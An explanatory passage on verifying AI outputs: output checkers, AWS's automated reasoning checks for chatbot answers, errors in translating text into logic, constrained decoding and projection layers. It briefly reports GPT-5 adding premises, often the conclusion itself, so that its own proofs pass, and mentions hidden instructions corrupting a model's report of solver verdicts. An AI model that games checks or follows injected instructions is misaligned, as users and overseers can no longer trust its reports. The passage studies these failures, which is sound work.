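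Checking every output also restores a guarantee about all inputs. If a wrapper releases an output only when it satisfies P, and otherwise returns "no answer", the wrapped system never releases an output that violates P on any input. Proving this requires reasoning only about the checker. However, if the underlying system is poor, the wrapper may often return "no answer".

### Checking a timetable

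How much computation a check takes depends on the claim. For example, a school might need to schedule 20 exams in ten time slots so that no student has two exams in the same slot. A program can check a finished timetable by comparing the slots of each pair of exams that share a student, which takes at most 190 comparisons. Finding the timetable could require searching through 10^20 possibilities.

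If a system instead reports that nine slots are too few, no single timetable can prove it, because the claim covers all 9^20 (about 10^19) ways to assign the exams to nine slots. Sometimes there is a short proof, such as one student who takes ten exams, but in general the user needs a certificate for this unsat verdict. A claim that ten is the smallest possible number of slots has the same difficulty, because a ten-slot timetable proves only that ten slots are enough.

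A system can apply P after producing an output, while producing it, or to correct it.

| Design | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check the finished output | no released output violates P | some requests get no answer |
| Restrict the output during generation | every completed output satisfies P | the output may be valid but poor |
| Repair the output | the result satisfies P, if any permitted output exists | the result may differ greatly from the original |

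### Amazon's checks on chatbot answers

A chatbot's answer is usually in English, so something must translate it into logic before a solver can check it. Amazon Web Services, which already used SMT solvers on access policies, has sold a service for this since August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

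1. Language models translate a company's policy document into a set of logical rules, M. People who know the policy can then correct the rules.
2. For each question and answer, three language models separately translate the text into assumptions A and a claim C.
3. If the three translations agree, an SMT solver compares A and C with the rules.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | C follows from M and A |
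| Invalid | M and A contradict C |
| Satisfiable | C may be true or false, depending on facts not given |
| Impossible | A contradicts M |
| Translation ambiguous | the translations disagree |

The solver establishes "valid" by showing that M, A and the negation of C have no common solution. A network verifier likewise negates the property it is checking.

In one of their examples, a park charges $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10 percent. Visitors may pay up to half the fee with credits, but doing so caps the discount at 25 percent. Each credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and credits are sold in lots of five. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot replies that the money is not enough.

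Without credits the visit costs $35.75, which seems to support the chatbot's answer. But buying 15 credits for $9 lowers the total to just under $35.34 with tax. The fee rises to $38.125, but the credits cover $15 of it and the visitor pays the remaining $23.125 in cash. The solver therefore returns "satisfiable", with one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which they do not. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, two language models that judged the chatbot's answer directly, both accepted it.

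An and colleagues tested the service three times on each of 563 question-answer pairs, using uncorrected rules. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 should have been "valid".

| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judgements, which must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
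| One language model with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

The solver wrongly approved far fewer answers than the language model judge did, mainly because it approved far fewer answers overall. It recognised only 15 percent of the valid ones. An answer approved by the solver is only slightly more likely to be valid than one approved by the language model.

AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), gives the accuracy at detecting correct responses as "up to 99%", and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In this test, accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42 percent. The result above 99 percent is what An and colleagues call soundness. Unlike a verifier's soundness, it is only the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a program that never approved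 anything would score 100 percent.

An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that, in a regulated industry, a wrong promise to a customer does more harm than sending a correct answer to a person for review. The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers judged valid from 9 to 46 percent. On an airline's refund policy, several hours of correcting the rules by hand removed the two wrong approvals and raised the share of valid answers recognised from 25 to 45.5 percent, but this test had only 62 cases.

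### When the formula does not match the text

Solvers rarely make mistakes on formulas of this size, so most of the risk lies in translating the text into a formula. The solver's verdict may not reveal a translation error. For example, if the text requires more than five staff and the formula requires fewer than five, the solver can satisfy either requirement, so the verdict can be the same for both. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) examined 950 translations by language models and found 260 that produced the same verdict as a reference translation but were not equivalent to it.

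Error rates vary with the task. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model translated one step of a program proof at a time, and 83 percent of the sampled translations were correct. Whole statements are harder to translate. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested an AI agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87 percent of the results as well-formed, but only 58 percent met the paper's criterion for correct meaning. Human reviewers disagreed with some judgments based on that criterion, but confirmed that at least 24 percent of the agent's outputs were well-formed but had the wrong meaning. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 wrote more well-formed program specifications than two other models, but only about a third of its well-formed specifications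 were faithful to the requirement.

Errors in translating a problem into constraints can cancel the advantage of using a solver. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on scheduling problems, travel problems and a logic puzzle. In most combinations of model and task, the models did better when they wrote the plan themselves than when they wrote constraints for a solver. In theory, writing the constraints should be easier than searching for a plan, because their length grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. The most common error in meaning was a wrongly stated constraint. For example, a model might end a meeting window at 16:00 instead of 18:00, and the solver would then find a plan that fit the wrong window. Some of the programs the models wrote stated no constraints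 and just printed a plan.

The models in that study are now old, but its method of judging plans is still useful. Amonkar and colleagues wrote the constraints by hand and checked every plan against them. When many requests share the same rules, as with exam timetables, people can write P once and let the model propose plans, with no translation at run time.

A model that both translates a problem into formal language and proves the conclusion can add premises to make the proof work. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic problems into Lean, then prove the conclusions in a second stage without being able to change the translation. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of the 105 cases they analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. A program can catch this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1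 instead mistranslated premises in the first stage, which this comparison can't detect. When the models translated and proved in one pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating.

One way to test a translation into logic is to reverse it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had language models translate 227 rules of Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. Without repairs, they were equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Letting a model find and fix the faulty step raised this to as much as 95 percent. The test misses conditions dropped in the first translation, because the English version lacks them too and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi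 and colleagues advise against using such translations in safety-critical systems without review by an expert in formal methods.

Another way is to derive the possible meanings without a language model. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) use a hand-built grammar of English, which gives two readings of "Every student read a book", one in which they all read the same book and one in which each may have read a different book. Their program accepts a translation if a solver proves it equivalent to one of the readings. On three sets of reasoning problems, a system that used only accepted translations correctly answered every question it attempted, but it attempted only 26, 57 and 70 percent of the questions. An accepted translation may still not have the intended meaning. For example, the grammar allows "Some A is not P" to mean that no A is P, which few speakers would intend.

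A language model often reports the solver's verdict to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) shows that hidden instructions in the text can corrupt this report even when the translation and the proof are right. Showing users the solver's own verdict is safer.

### Removing continuations that cannot succeed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a program picks one of the tokens. In constrained decoding, the program first removes the tokens that cannot lead to a valid output and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) covers the common case in which a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language, defines the valid outputs.

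A constraint solver can do the same for arithmetic conditions. Suppose a model must write a worker's hours for three days as single digits that add up to 20.

| Written so far | What the solver deduces | Digits left |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the other two digits add up to at most 18 | 2 to 9 |
| 4 | the last digit is at most 9 | 7 to 9 |
| 4, 7 | the total must be 20 | 9 |

This is constraint propagation, with the language model supplying the guesses. A program that checked only whether the total had passed 20 would have allowed "4, 1", which no third digit can complete.

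For harder constraints, such as those on an exam timetable, it can take a long search to decide whether a partial output has a valid completion. A program can instead use a relaxation, which never removes a valid continuation but may leave some dead ends. The program must be able to backtrack when it reaches a dead end, and it should check the finished output.

Removing tokens can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose a model assigns Ana or Ben to each of two nights, and nobody may work both. It gives Ana a 90 percent probability of working the first night. For the second night, it gives her 99 percent if she worked the first and 90 percent if Ben did.

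| Plan | Without constraints | With invalid tokens removed | Model's preference among valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ana | 89.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, Ben | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| Ben, Ana | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| Ben, Ben | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Either name can begin a valid plan, so the program removes nothing at the first step and usually picks Ana. It then has to pick Ben. The resulting plan is one tenth as likely under the model as the other valid plan.

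*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) describes an extreme case. A model had to write a sentence about an actress, with the word "uses" on both sides of "and". With XGrammar, a widely used tool for constrained decoding, the model wrote a normal sentence, repeated the word "end" dozens of times, and then added "and uses" near the length limit. The paper's method also estimates how likely each continuation is to satisfy the constraint later, and it produced an ordinary sentence. In the example with two nights, exact estimates of this kind would give the percentages in the last column.

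*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models and found that, with the same prompt and output format, constrained decoding generally matched or improved accuracy. Earlier studies had reported that constraints make models reason less well, and the paper traced most of that loss to differences in prompts and formats, such as making a model write its reasoning inside a data format. Rules about the answer's content improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percent. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, requiring a four-letter answer raised one model's score from 86.8 to 89.9 percent. Constraints on the reasoning itself were less reliable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 percent.

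Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed prompt, format and line of reasoning, removing invalid tokens never lowers the probability of a correct answer, provided that answer is valid. In the two-night example, both valid plans become more likely, but if "Ben, Ana" is the right plan, its probability rises only from 9 to 10 percent.

Training can reduce the conflict between a model and its constraints. *GrammarRL* (2026) trained models to write well under a given grammar. This raised their scores on three tasks by 9.8 points on average and did not slow generation.

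### Moving an output into the permitted set

If the output consists of numbers, a program can correct it instead of rejecting it. Projection replaces the output y with the closest point of the permitted set C:

minimise ‖y′ − y‖² subject to y′ ∈ C.

Suppose two power plants must together supply exactly 100 megawatts, and neither can supply more than 60. A neural network outputs 70 and 45. Reducing the first to 60 gives a total of 105, which is still too much. The closest allowed values are 60 and 40.

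The closest point need not be a good one. If an hour's supply costs $50 per megawatt from the first plant and $20 from the second, this plan costs $3,800, while taking 40 megawatts from the first and 60 from the second would cost $3,200. *Pinet* (2025) makes projection the network's last layer, so the network learns with the correction in place. The method requires C to be convex. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) cautions that researchers know less about how far from the optimum such layers leave the result, particularly when they change the output a lot.

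The guarantee is weaker for nonlinear constraints. *HardNet++* (2026) moves the output toward the permitted set in repeated steps and proves that, under certain assumptions, the steps converge to it. A small violation may remain after finitely many steps, so the program should still check P, with a tolerance if the application allows one.

When the outputs must be whole numbers, the repair is an integer program. For example, it could remove all the clashes from an exam timetable by moving as few exams as possible. This may be as hard as making a new timetable, but the solver can stop early, because any timetable without clashes is valid even if another would need fewer changes. If no permitted output exists, for example when the two plants must supply 130 megawatts, the system needs a fallback.

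Controllers need more than a check on the current output, because a permitted action can lead to a state from which no later actions can keep the system within its limits. In the earlier example, the state x becomes 2x + u at each step. Suppose u must lie between −1 and 1, and x between −5 and 5. If a network outputs u = 0.5 at x = 0.8, the next state is 2.1, which is within the limit. But even with the strongest correction, u = −1, at every later step, x rises to 3.2 and then to 5.4, which exceeds the limit.

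A run-time filter therefore has to keep x in a smaller set, here between −1 and 1. From any point in this set, setting u = −x leaves the state unchanged, so a safe action always exists. At x = 0.8, the filter changes u from 0.5 to −0.6, the closest value that keeps the next state in the set. This set is an invariant, like those that abstract interpretation finds for loops. The proof needs a model of the physical system but not of the network, and it fails if that model is wrong, for instance if it omits a delay in the brakes.

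### What a formula leaves out

Many requirements cannot be stated precisely. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), a repost of an AWS article, states that automated reasoning "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment". One can still check the parts of an output that are subject to precise requirements, such as whether the refund promised in a reply to a grieving customer follows from the policy, even though no formula determines whether the reply is kind.

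A partial check can mislead people who take it for a complete one. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The service may label the claim valid if the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine. Adding the variable solves this case, but somebody has to anticipate the need for it. The service only reports its findings, so the company using it must decide whether to block an answer, revise it or send it to a person.

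An output can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. For the competition problems, Nguyen and colleagues allowed any whole number from 0 to 999, so 999 of the 1,000 allowed answers to each problem are wrong. A timetable without clashes may put every exam at six in the morning. An objective can express some preferences, for example by penalizing early exams, and integer programming can then use it to choose among the valid timetables. Where no objective captures what people want, they have to measure how often the released answers are useful, as well as how often those answers break a rule.
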